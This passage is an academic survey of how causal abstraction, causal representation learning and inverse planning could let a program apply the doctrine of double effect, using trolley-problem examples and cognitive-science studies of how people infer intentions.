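Merging variables isn't always a mistake. Nobody needs a variable for every molecule in the trolley, and the field of causal abstraction studies when a coarse causal model can stand in for a fine one. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains the basic requirement as agreement between two ways of predicting the result of an intervention:

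1. Carry out the intervention in the fine model, then summarize the result in coarse terms.
2. Carry out the corresponding intervention directly in the coarse model.

Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine one if the two results agree for every allowed intervention. They also require that whenever an experimenter can add a second intervention to a first in the fine model, the same is possible in the coarse model.

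Suppose two factories dump W₁ and W₂ tonnes of waste, which make people ill in two villages:

- people ill in village A := W₁ + 3W₂
- people ill in village B := 2W₁

Each tonne of waste makes three people ill, whichever factory it comes from, so the coarse equation "total ill := 3 × total waste" always gives the right total. Four tonnes from the first factory make 4 people ill in A and 8 in B. One tonne from the first and three from the second make 10 ill in A and 2 in B. The total is 12 both times. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that such an equation works for linear models in general when the effects of each cause add up to the same amount.

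If each tonne from the second factory made only one person ill, in village A, the same four tonnes would make 12 people ill in the first case and 6 in the second, so total waste would have no definite effect. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a real case like this, in which researchers treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got contradictory results because one kind of cholesterol raises the risk and another lowers it. Two diets could raise total cholesterol equally and have opposite effects on the risk.

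Even a perfectly consistent coarse model can leave out what matters morally. If a manager moves three tonnes from the first factory to the second, six more people fall ill in village A and six fewer in village B. The coarse model shows no change, so a double-effect reasoner using it would find no harm to assess.

The same conflict arises over cutoffs. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) considers patients who take 300, 400, 500 or 600 mg of aspirin. A model may record only whether they took aspirin if every dose would have the same outcome. Suppose the trolley hits the person on the loop with a force from 0 to 10, where a force of 3 is enough to stop the trolley and a force of 5 is enough to injure the person. "Not injured" then covers both a force of 4, which saves the five, and a force of 0, which doesn't, so there is no single answer to whether the five would have lived if the person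 had not been injured.

Moving the cutoff to 3 makes the coarse model consistent, because every force on the same side of it has the same effect on the trolley. But the morally relevant cutoff is the force at which the effect on the person changes, so a program that chose its cutoffs by causal consistency alone would choose the wrong one here.

### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too permissive. In one of their examples, two models each have two yes-or-no variables. X₁ causes X₂ in the first model, but neither variable causes the other in the second. If experimenters may set only X₁ in the first model and must always set both variables to the same value in the second, the two models count as exact transformations of each other. If X₁ is a harm and X₂ is a rescue, a model in which the harm is a means to the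 rescue is then equivalent to one in which the two are causally unconnected.

They remove this loophole by letting the summary of the variables determine which interventions correspond to which, so nobody can choose a convenient match. In their preferred version, constructive abstraction, the modeller sorts the fine variables into separate groups, turns each group into one coarse variable, and drops any that are left over. Every intervention on the coarse variables must have a counterpart in the fine model.

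Beckers and Halpern's definition also covers single cases, which a but-for test needs. It matches each setting of the outside influences in the fine model to one in the coarse model, and requires both models to give the same result under every allowed intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues compare only probabilities and leave counterfactuals to future work. Under their definition, the two models of the crash-dummy trials are exact transformations of each other because they predicted the same results for every experiment, even though they disagreed about how often the hit was a but-for cause.

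Some questions have no coarse version. In another of their examples, a campaign uses two advertisements to influence 99 voters, and the coarse model records only the total vote in each of three groups of 33. Both models can represent showing an advertisement, but only the detailed one can represent making voter 3 vote yes, because no setting of a group's total corresponds to that change. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls such a change a partial intervention on a coarse variable. If a trolley model has one variable for the deaths of the five, keeping one of them alive is also a partial intervention, so HERA could not test whether that person's death was a means to something else.

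Overlapping variables are also a problem because they can't always be set independently. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels and two coarse variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so setting one count can limit the values the other can take. Similarly, if a learner returned "Rufus dies" and "at least one person dies", no intervention could make the first true and the second false.

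### Nothing in the theorems selects the moral level

The theory gives no reason to expect that a learner with enough data would settle on the variables a moral reasoner needs. Rubenstein and colleagues say they provide no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. Beckers and Halpern observe that abstraction means ignoring inessential differences, and that what counts as inessential depends partly on who is judging and may depend on the application. For example, which village falls ill matters to the villagers, even though it is inessential to someone measuring total illness.

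Identifiability theorems don't fill the gap either, because each one takes the true variables, z, as given. If z describes forces and fractures, a method succeeds by recovering them. The assumptions that mainly determine how finely a method separates the variables don't concern harm either. According to *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), these are assumptions about what stays the same across datasets and about the form of the equations, and they matter more than the choice of algorithm.

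Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using this kind of theory to ask whether all the best solutions to a learning problem share a desired property, rather than whether the learned variables match some "true" ones. For a double-effect reasoner, that property could be the verdict. In Louis's case, every solution that only reorders or rescales the two deaths gives the same intentions once someone has named the coordinates and set the cutoffs, but the solutions that mix the deaths do not. A proof that all the best solutions agree on a verdict would be more useful to a moral reasoner than a proof that they agree on the variables up to scale, but nobody appears to have attempted one.

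### A few labels

The most direct way to give coordinates a meaning is to show the program some images in which a person has marked who is injured, who is dead and whether the lever is up. If the coordinates are already separate, this takes few labels. With ten yes-or-no coordinates, "dead" could match any of the ten, and either value could mean dead, which makes 20 candidates. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each is 1 half the time. The first label eliminates the candidate that has the right coordinate but the values reversed, and each label eliminates, on average, half of whichever of the other 18 remain. After ten labelled images, the expected number of wrong candidates left is about 0.02.

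However, causes and effects are not independent. If the hit and the death have the same value in 95% of images, there is a 60% chance that they have the same value in all ten labelled images. In that case, the labels cannot show which coordinate represents the death.

Labels also help with cutoffs, because a rising function keeps the cases in order. Suppose people have marked injuries of severity 2 and 4 as minor, and those of severity 7 and 9 as serious. If the program sets its cutoff halfway between its outputs for 4 and 7, the cutoff falls at severity 5.5 with the encoder that returns s and at about 5.9 with the one that returns s³/100. The two then disagree only about people between those values, whereas before they disagreed about everyone between 5 and 7.9. More labels between 4 and 7 would narrow the gap further, if people could agree on how to label those cases.

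In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema and van Erven (2025) turn this approach into a method that first uses causal representation learning to find the variables, then learns to align them with concepts people understand. They prove guarantees about the correctness of the learned concepts and the number of labels needed. The method requires no interventions, and it worked on synthetic data and image benchmarks.

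Fokkema and van Erven address concept leakage, in which a learned concept also carries unrelated information. If a concept called "injured" also recorded whether an ambulance was in the picture, a program that set it to "no" would remove the ambulance along with the injury. A rescue that depended on the ambulance would then seem to depend on the injury. They say that earlier remedies are heuristic, need a lot of human annotation, or make strong assumptions, such as that the concepts are independent.

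A label can also describe a whole dataset, such as "recorded at high speed", without describing any concept in it. In the framework of Yi and colleagues, such labels determine the concepts only up to the transformations that the assumed class of models allows. The labels can separate the coordinates, but a person must still name each coordinate.

### Descriptions of features in pretrained models

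Researchers might take the variable "injury" from a large pretrained model, since such models already contain features that respond to recognizable things. They often have a program write a description of each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds. In their paper on interpreting language models, Joshi and colleagues write that a good description predicts when the feature will be active on new text, but does not establish that the feature plays the causal role of the concept described. They also cite findings that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure.

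A feature labelled "person injured" might actually respond to stretchers. It would predict injuries well, since stretchers and injuries go together, but switching it off would give the model's representation of a scene without stretchers, so the but-for test would measure the effect of removing stretchers instead of injuries.

Some versions, such as the sparse shift autoencoders described by Joshi and colleagues, do have guarantees. These autoencoders learn from pairs of examples that differ in an unknown set of concepts, and they recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. Order and scale remain ambiguous, as before, and someone still has to name the coordinates and set the cutoffs.

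### Learning yes-or-no variables directly

A reasoner that needs yes-or-no effects can learn them in that form. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, object that if a continuous coordinate is learned first and split afterwards, the meaning of the threshold can shift with the scale. They instead assume that every latent variable is either 0 or 1, that the variables form a causal graph, and that each one directly affects only some of the recorded quantities, such as certain pixels. They prove that, for almost all parameter values, ordinary data without interventions or labelled environments then determine the variables up to their order, with no scale left to interpret. A version of the theorem covers ordered levels, which would suit "unhurt, injured, dead".

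Louis's bomb illustrates the proof. The two variables, whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies, have four joint states, which can be relabeled in 24 ways. Only eight keep the variables separate, because they do no more than swap them or flip their 0s and 1s. One of the other 16 recodes the states as "Rufus dies" and "exactly one dies." Suppose some pixels show only Rufus and others only Sibella. Under this recoding, Rufus's pixels depend on the first coordinate, but Sibella's depend on both. The second coordinate therefore affects only Sibella's pixels, which are a subset of those the first affects. Zhang and colleagues assume that no variable's pixels are a subset of another's, which excludes all 16.

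Eight possibilities remain, and a further assumption excludes the flips. It requires a recorded quantity to be higher when all the variables that affect it are 1 than when any of them is 0. The state that gives the higher readings is therefore labelled 1, whether or not a person would call that state "dead". A person lying on the track makes some pixels brighter and others darker than the same person standing up, so the assumption may fail whichever state is labelled 1.

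The estimation has three stages:

1. Fit the probability of each combination of latent values, and the effect of each variable on the recorded quantities, with a penalty that favours few links.
2. Draw a new set of latent values from the fitted probabilities.
3. Run a standard graph-learning method, Greedy Equivalence Search, on those values.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 computer-drawn images of a seesaw. Two variables recorded whether each of two balls was on the right-hand tray. A ball on the left rose with probability 0.8 when both balls were there and 0.2 otherwise. When the left ball was up, it usually revealed a fourth ball behind it. The method recovered all three causal arrows from images reduced to 16 by 16 black-and-white cells. The main theorem assumes that every combination of values can occur, but the method succeeded even though the fourth ball was never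 visible when the left ball was down.

Zhang and colleagues named these variables by switching on one at a time, mapping which cells changed, and recognizing the balls. They had also told the program to look for four variables, since the method doesn't yet estimate the number. The fourth variable records whether the last ball is visible, although the ball is present in every image. A program that learned "body visible" in the same way might report that moving a parked wagon had killed someone, when the move had only revealed a body that was already there.

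In another application, the designers of a mathematics test named the variables. Zhang and colleagues analysed how long 620 American students spent on 29 questions to learn how seven skills, such as algebra and reasoning, affect one another. The test's documentation listed which skills each question required, so the variable for algebra was identified before the program ran.

Two limits matter for double effect. The pixels that show a death may well be a subset of those that show the hit, which would break the assumption the method relies on to separate the variables. The method also recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence. In the seesaw, both tray balls affect the left ball, and this collider determines the direction of every arrow, but in a graph without a collider the method could confuse a means with a side effect.

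Yes-or-no recordings are also less informative than continuous ones. In simulations with 13 latent variables and 81 true links, including those to the recorded quantities, the method averaged about 14 errors with 7,000 yes-or-no samples and about one with 7,000 continuous samples.

### Values from outside the data

Once every name, direction and cutoff has been fixed using labels, the program can identify that Rufus is dead, but not that his death is bad. HERA lists values separately from its equations, so changing a value changes no prediction. Two modellers could agree about every recording and every causal arrow while one assigns a death −1 and the other assigns it 0, and no further recording of events would give a reason to prefer either value.

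Louis's case shows that the reasoner needs two valuations of the same coordinate, "Rufus dies". It needs Louis's own valuation, in which the death is worth +100, to work out what he intends. It also needs a moral valuation, in which the death is a serious harm, to judge whether the intended effect is bad.

It would be a mistake to take amounts of harm from the learned scale, because two encoders can rank every injury in the same order and still lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose an act causes one person an injury of severity 8 to spare two others injuries of severity 5 each. If the program treats the encoder's output as the amount of harm, then with the encoder that returns s, the act prevents 10 units and causes 8, so the good outweighs the bad. With the encoder that returns s³/100, the act prevents 2.5 and causes 5.12, so the verdict reverses. In practice, each person's injury may have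 its own coordinate with its own scale, and then even the ranking between people is lost. Someone has to decide how many injuries of one kind are as bad as one of another.

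## Inferring intentions from observed behaviour

A camera can record the bomb exploding at Rufus's table, but not that Louis wanted Rufus dead. A learner has to infer aims from pixels, as it does injuries and deaths, but an aim is harder to find than a hidden injury. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), someone raises a hand and hits a person who has suddenly got up from a chair. The agent may have meant to strike that person, or to show that they were eager to answer a question. The movement and the harm are the same in both cases, but people may blame the agent more if the strike was intended.

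In a causal model, an aim affects the world only through what the agent does. Once we know the situation and exactly what the agent did, the aim tells us nothing more about the effects:

P(effects | act, aim) = P(effects | act)

Hidden physical variables, by contrast, can affect what happens after the act. Whether the railway switch works changes where the trolley goes after somebody pulls the lever, so film of the aftermath contains evidence about the switch. It adds no evidence about why the person pulled the lever. The evidence for that is which act the person chose, what the alternatives were, and how much trouble the person took.

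### A machine's own aims and other people's

A program that evaluates its own plan may not need behavioural evidence of its intentions, because a classical planner receives its goal as an input. It can also test whether its plan depends on a particular effect by removing that effect from its model and checking whether it would still choose the same plan.

This works only if the program stores its goal in a form it can look up. A neural network trained with rewards may not, in which case its developers have to infer its aims from what it does, much as we infer a bystander's.

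### Inverse planning

Inverse planning is the standard method for inferring aims. An observer using it assumes that an agent weighs the reward of each act against its drawbacks, and reasons back from the act to the rewards that would make it a sensible choice.

Suppose a bystander pulls a lever that sends a trolley towards Bob on the side track. Beforehand, we think there is a 95% chance that the bystander is a rescuer, who values each life at 1, and a 5% chance that the bystander is a killer, who values Bob's death at 4 and cares about nobody else. Let U be the reward of pulling minus its cost, with leaving the lever alone worth 0. People don't always choose the best option, so we use a common formula that makes better options more likely:

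P(pull) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

If five people are on the main track and the lever costs 1 to pull, U is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the rescuer and 4 − 1 = 3 for the killer. Both pull with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that someone who pulled is a killer:

0.05 × P(pull | killer) / (0.05 × P(pull | killer) + 0.95 × P(pull | rescuer))

The table gives the result for an easy lever and for a stiff one that carries a penalty of 3 when pulled, with five people or nobody on the main track.

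| Main track | Cost of pulling | Rescuer pulls | Killer pulls | Killer, given a pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Five people | 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 5% |
| Nobody | 1 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 30% |
| Nobody | 3 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 68% |

Pulling the lever when there is nobody to save is evidence of a wish to kill, and the evidence is stronger if the lever is stiff. If there are five people to save, pulling it is not evidence for either aim, however stiff the lever is, because saving them and killing would justify the pull equally well. The 5% is what we assumed at the start. People most often dispute double effect in cases of this kind, where one act has both a good and a bad effect.

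### Predicting judgments about the trolley

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) used inverse planning to predict how people judge trolley cases. It represents each case as an influence diagram, a causal model with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for what the agent values. An effect counts as intended if removing it from the diagram would change the agent's best choice. This test is a forerunner of the definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner.

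The observer in the model doesn't know what the agent values, and starts from some general expectations. There is a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, for each track separately, there is a 5% chance that the agent wants the people on it dead. If the agent's brother is on a track, there is a 55% chance that the agent follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case the brother counts as much as 30 strangers. The program then works as follows:

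1. Draw a set of desires and a norm at random from these expectations.
2. Work out what an agent with those values would do and which effects that agent would intend.
3. Keep the draw if the predicted action matches the observed one, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the agent intended harm in the draws that are left.

Suppose the agent diverts the trolley from one stranger towards two. Most well-meaning agents would have left the switch alone, so the program discards most draws of well-meaning agents, and ill-meaning agents make up a larger share of the draws that remain. If the one person is instead the agent's brother, many draws with the loved-ones norm also remain, and the probability that the agent intended to kill falls.

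The model converts this probability, p, into a score for how permissible the act is:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p)))

The score is 0.80 when p is 0.1 and 0.20 when p is 0.5. The final prediction gives this score a weight of 80% and gives the other 20% to a similar score for the number of lives saved minus the number lost.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people to read stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether the act was permissible, whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did so in order to spare those on the main track. They also used a slider to say whether Hank believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should count.

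In every combination, participants were more likely to think Hank acted to save than to kill. They most often saw an intention to kill when the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it sent the trolley towards the brother. The model's predictions correlated closely with the average answers (0.97), although the model has several adjustable parameters. A simpler version with three main parameters instead of five still reached 0.95.

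Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also applied the model to cases outside the experiment. In the loop case, as under the later definition, the agent intends the trolley to hit the person but does not intend the death. In another case, one person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch further along leads to an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own because it sends the trolley towards the five, but someone who plans to throw the second switch as well intends to save everybody. A double-effect reasoner that judged each act separately, without inferring the rest of the plan, would get this case wrong.

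The study describes how people judge, which differs from applying the doctrine of double effect. Under the doctrine, an intention to harm always counts against an act, whereas *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews when a wrongdoer's mental states affect people's moral judgments and when they don't. The participants and the program also received the track layout and everyone's position in advance, so neither had to extract this information from an image.

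### The agent, the patient and the fireball

Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) used animations instead of stories in *Moral dynamics*. Each clip shows an agent, a patient and a fireball, drawn as simple shapes. The fireball burns the patient, who can't see it. The agent can see it and is immune. The agent pushes the patient into the fireball in some clips and the fireball into the patient in others.

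Earlier researchers had explained moral judgments about similar clips by visual features such as distance, speed and contact. Sosa and colleagues argue instead that viewers use what they see to infer what the agent wants. In their model, an agent who works hard to bring about a harm must value it highly, so that

badness of the agent ∝ reward from the harm ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the forces the agent applies at each moment. Only effort directed at the harm counts. If the agent runs in circles beforehand, the model ignores it.

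In the first experiment, 46 people watched 11 pairs of clips and said which clip in each pair was worse. In 79% of their answers, they chose the clip in which the agent made more effort, and a majority chose it in ten of the 11 pairs.

The second experiment used 17 clips. In it, 42 people rated how much effort the agent made, and another 41 rated how bad its behaviour was. The third experiment used 20 clips and kept the answers of 209 people, who rated the agent's effort, causal role, responsibility or badness. Sosa and colleagues then compared several ways to predict the moral ratings. The rival model used eight visual features, including the distance the agent travelled, whether each shape was moving, and whether the agent touched the patient or the fireball. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings.

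| Model | Second experiment: badness | Third experiment: badness | Third experiment: responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Causal role | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Effort and causal role | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Eight visual features | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The visual features fit the average ratings at least as well as effort does, but a model with eight adjustable weights can closely fit 17 or 20 clips even if its explanation is wrong. A better test is how well each model predicts ratings it was not fitted to. In the second experiment, the features predicted these ratings about as well as effort and causal role combined. In the third, effort alone predicted badness better than the features did, and effort combined with causal role predicted responsibility better. When Sosa and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately, effort was the best predictor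 of badness for 30 of 52 people, and the features were best for six.

These results support the idea that people judge badness by the effort they see, but they are weaker evidence that a program could do the same. The effort scores in the table are average ratings from other participants. Effort computed from the simulated forces had a correlation of about 0.9 with those ratings, but only 0.72 with badness in both experiments. Whether the agent was moving correlated more strongly with badness, at 0.92 in the second experiment and 0.88 in the third.

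Sosa and colleagues wrote each scene in code and generated the movements with an existing physics engine. They also specified which shape was the agent, which was the patient, and what each could see, so no part of the model learned visual perception. A system that started from video would have to find these objects itself, perhaps with slots, and then estimate the forces between them.

The stiff lever illustrates another limitation of using effort to apply double effect. Effort indicates how much the agent wanted the overall result, but not which part of it they wanted. Someone who strains to push a person in front of a trolley may be desperate to save the five, without wanting the person to die.

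### Effort to help and effort to harm

In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg compare effort and intention directly. In their animations, a red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue figure can move boxes into or out of the way. Their program represents blue's attitude as a number, positive if blue wants red to succeed and negative if blue wants red to fail. It starts with no information about this number and uses Bayes' rule to revise its estimate after each of blue's moves.

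The program's conclusions about blue's intentions correlated at 0.93 with participants' conclusions. Other participants rated how responsible blue was for the outcome. A combination of blue's intention and whether red would have succeeded without blue predicted those ratings with a correlation of 0.93. When effort replaced intention, the correlation fell to 0.74, because blue may work hard to help red and fail. Predictions based on four visual features had a correlation of 0.65 with the ratings.

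In a second experiment, blue could also pretend. In one scene, blue walks to a box and picks it up as if to clear the path, then puts it back, and red runs out of time. The program allowed for a difference between what blue wants and what blue wants red to believe. Its inferences about intention correlated with participants' judgments at 0.94.

More observation did not always make people more certain. In a third experiment, participants who saw blue hinder red in exactly the same way twice disagreed more about blue's intentions than those who saw it once. Wu and colleagues call this result puzzling.

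### Intentions in real video

The programs described so far received a list of possible aims and a complete description of the scene. Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLM*, start from video of people in everyday settings and produce a description in words, such as "make coffee". They adapt two copies of a pretrained video-language model, a network that takes video and text and generates text:

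1. The first copy watches the video, reads a question about the person's intention, and proposes several possible goals.
2. The second copy scores up to five of these against the video and selects the most likely one.

The system learned from examples that people had labelled with the correct intention. It reached up to 80% accuracy on two sets of video questions, which matched human performance and was 30% above the baseline. A program therefore no longer needs a handwritten list of aims to recognize ordinary ones.

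The doctrine of double effect requires more than this. Rahimi and colleagues assume that the person in the video is not deceiving anyone or pursuing an unattainable goal, so they treat the goal and the intention as the same thing. They note, however, that someone may appear to help while pursuing a selfish aim. Blue's trick with the box would violate their assumption. A short description of the goal also leaves out the means. "Save the five" would correctly describe the goal in the switch case, in the loop case, and when a person pushes someone in front of the trolley.

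If someone asked such a system whether Bob's death was part of the plan, its answer would be just another sentence of text. A high score on questions about making coffee would give little reason to trust that answer.

### Desires and beliefs together

An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and what it believes. Someone who sends a trolley towards Bob may want him dead, or may think the side track is empty. Inverse planning can distinguish these explanations only if we already know something about the person's desires or beliefs.

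*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that we can remain uncertain about an agent's beliefs even if we know exactly what it is trying to achieve. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to make a good outcome as likely as possible. It knows precisely how well each treatment works on ordinary patients. We want to predict which one it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The table gives the chance of a good outcome under two causal models that the AI might hold, calculated from the equations in the example.

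| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fixed blood pressure, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fixed blood pressure, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit all the AI's past actions and their outcomes, but they imply opposite treatments for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on what such an agent might do, which sometimes rule out a decision. They also prove that one cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful an agent believes its actions to be.

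The same gap appears in the trolley problem. Suppose a bystander pulls the lever, the trolley hits a person on the side track, and the five survive. If the bystander believed that the side track loops back towards the five, so that only a body could stop the trolley, hitting the person was part of the plan. If the bystander believed that the track leads away, it was not. The pull looks the same in both cases. We could tell them apart by offering the choice again with the side track visibly empty. A bystander who believes in the loop would have no reason to pull, but one who believes the track leads away would still pull.

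*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem that generalizes this kind of test. If we know an agent's utilities and observe its responses to enough local interventions on its environment, we can reconstruct the causal model behind its choices. The reconstruction is more accurate when the agent's choices are closer to optimal. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of exact observations of the agent's policy, which nobody has for a human bystander. It also doesn't specify whose variables the recovered model uses, so the "hit" and the "death" might not appear in it separately.

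### Goals as latent variables

In principle, causal representation learning could treat a goal as a latent variable that helps to produce the video. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an intention follows from desires and beliefs, so a learner would need to recover both before it could compute the intention. No published method appears to guarantee this recovery, so we have to infer its requirements from theorems about other latent variables.

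Causal representation learning usually assumes that different latent values give different observations. The bystander at the lever violates this assumption when the latent variable is intention. If five people are on the main track, a bystander who wants to save them and one who wants to kill the person on the side track behave identically. More recordings of the same situation would not help to distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require observations of the same agent in situations where the two aims favour different acts.

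Such situations can be simulated so that no one is hurt. Suppose we add a second lever, which also costs 1 to pull but sends the trolley to an empty track. The same formula for choice, extended to three options, gives a 27% chance that a rescuer pulls the lever that kills Bob and a 94% chance that a killer does. Choosing that lever once raises the probability that the bystander is a killer from 5% to 16%, and choosing it four times in a row raises it to 89%. This calculation assumes that the bystander keeps the same aim and does not suspect a test.

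These are interventions on the agent's options. Many of the identifiability theorems also require an intervention on each latent variable, which here means changing what the agent wants. Researchers can do this easily with programmed agents. They could run one of Wu and colleagues' scenes with a helpful blue figure, then rerun it from the same starting point with a hostile one. This would give the before-and-after pairs that Brehmer and colleagues require. But the programmer would already have written the variable into the simulation, as with a simulated death.

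Researchers can change what people want within a game by paying them to help or hinder another player, but they cannot ethically make bystanders want someone dead. Instructions to help or hinder may also leave other motives in place, such as a wish to look kind, so they are closer to soft interventions than perfect ones.

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a related problem and shows what a guarantee for inferring intentions might require. It considers an agent that practises many skills, each described by a list of d numbers, and its guarantee requires skills that vary in all d directions. By analogy, a learner that only watched rescuers could not find out how a killer differs from them. However, the result concerns the agent's representation of its environment, and the training program chooses the skills,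 whereas an observer doesn't know a stranger's aims.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) studies the features of a language model's answers that determine how highly people rate them. If the data come from sufficiently varied environments, among other conditions, a learner can recover these features as a block, up to an invertible transformation, but the individual features may remain mixed. If a bystander's motives were recovered only in this sense, "wants to save the five" and "wants Bob dead" could remain mixed, and the doctrine of double effect depends on separating them.

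Even a learner that separated them could not determine their scale from the agent's choices. If we double every reward and cost in the lever example and make the agent half as sensitive to them, every choice keeps the same probability. This doesn't affect the test for intention, which only compares options. But, as with injuries, a person would have to supply labels to fix the scale's direction.
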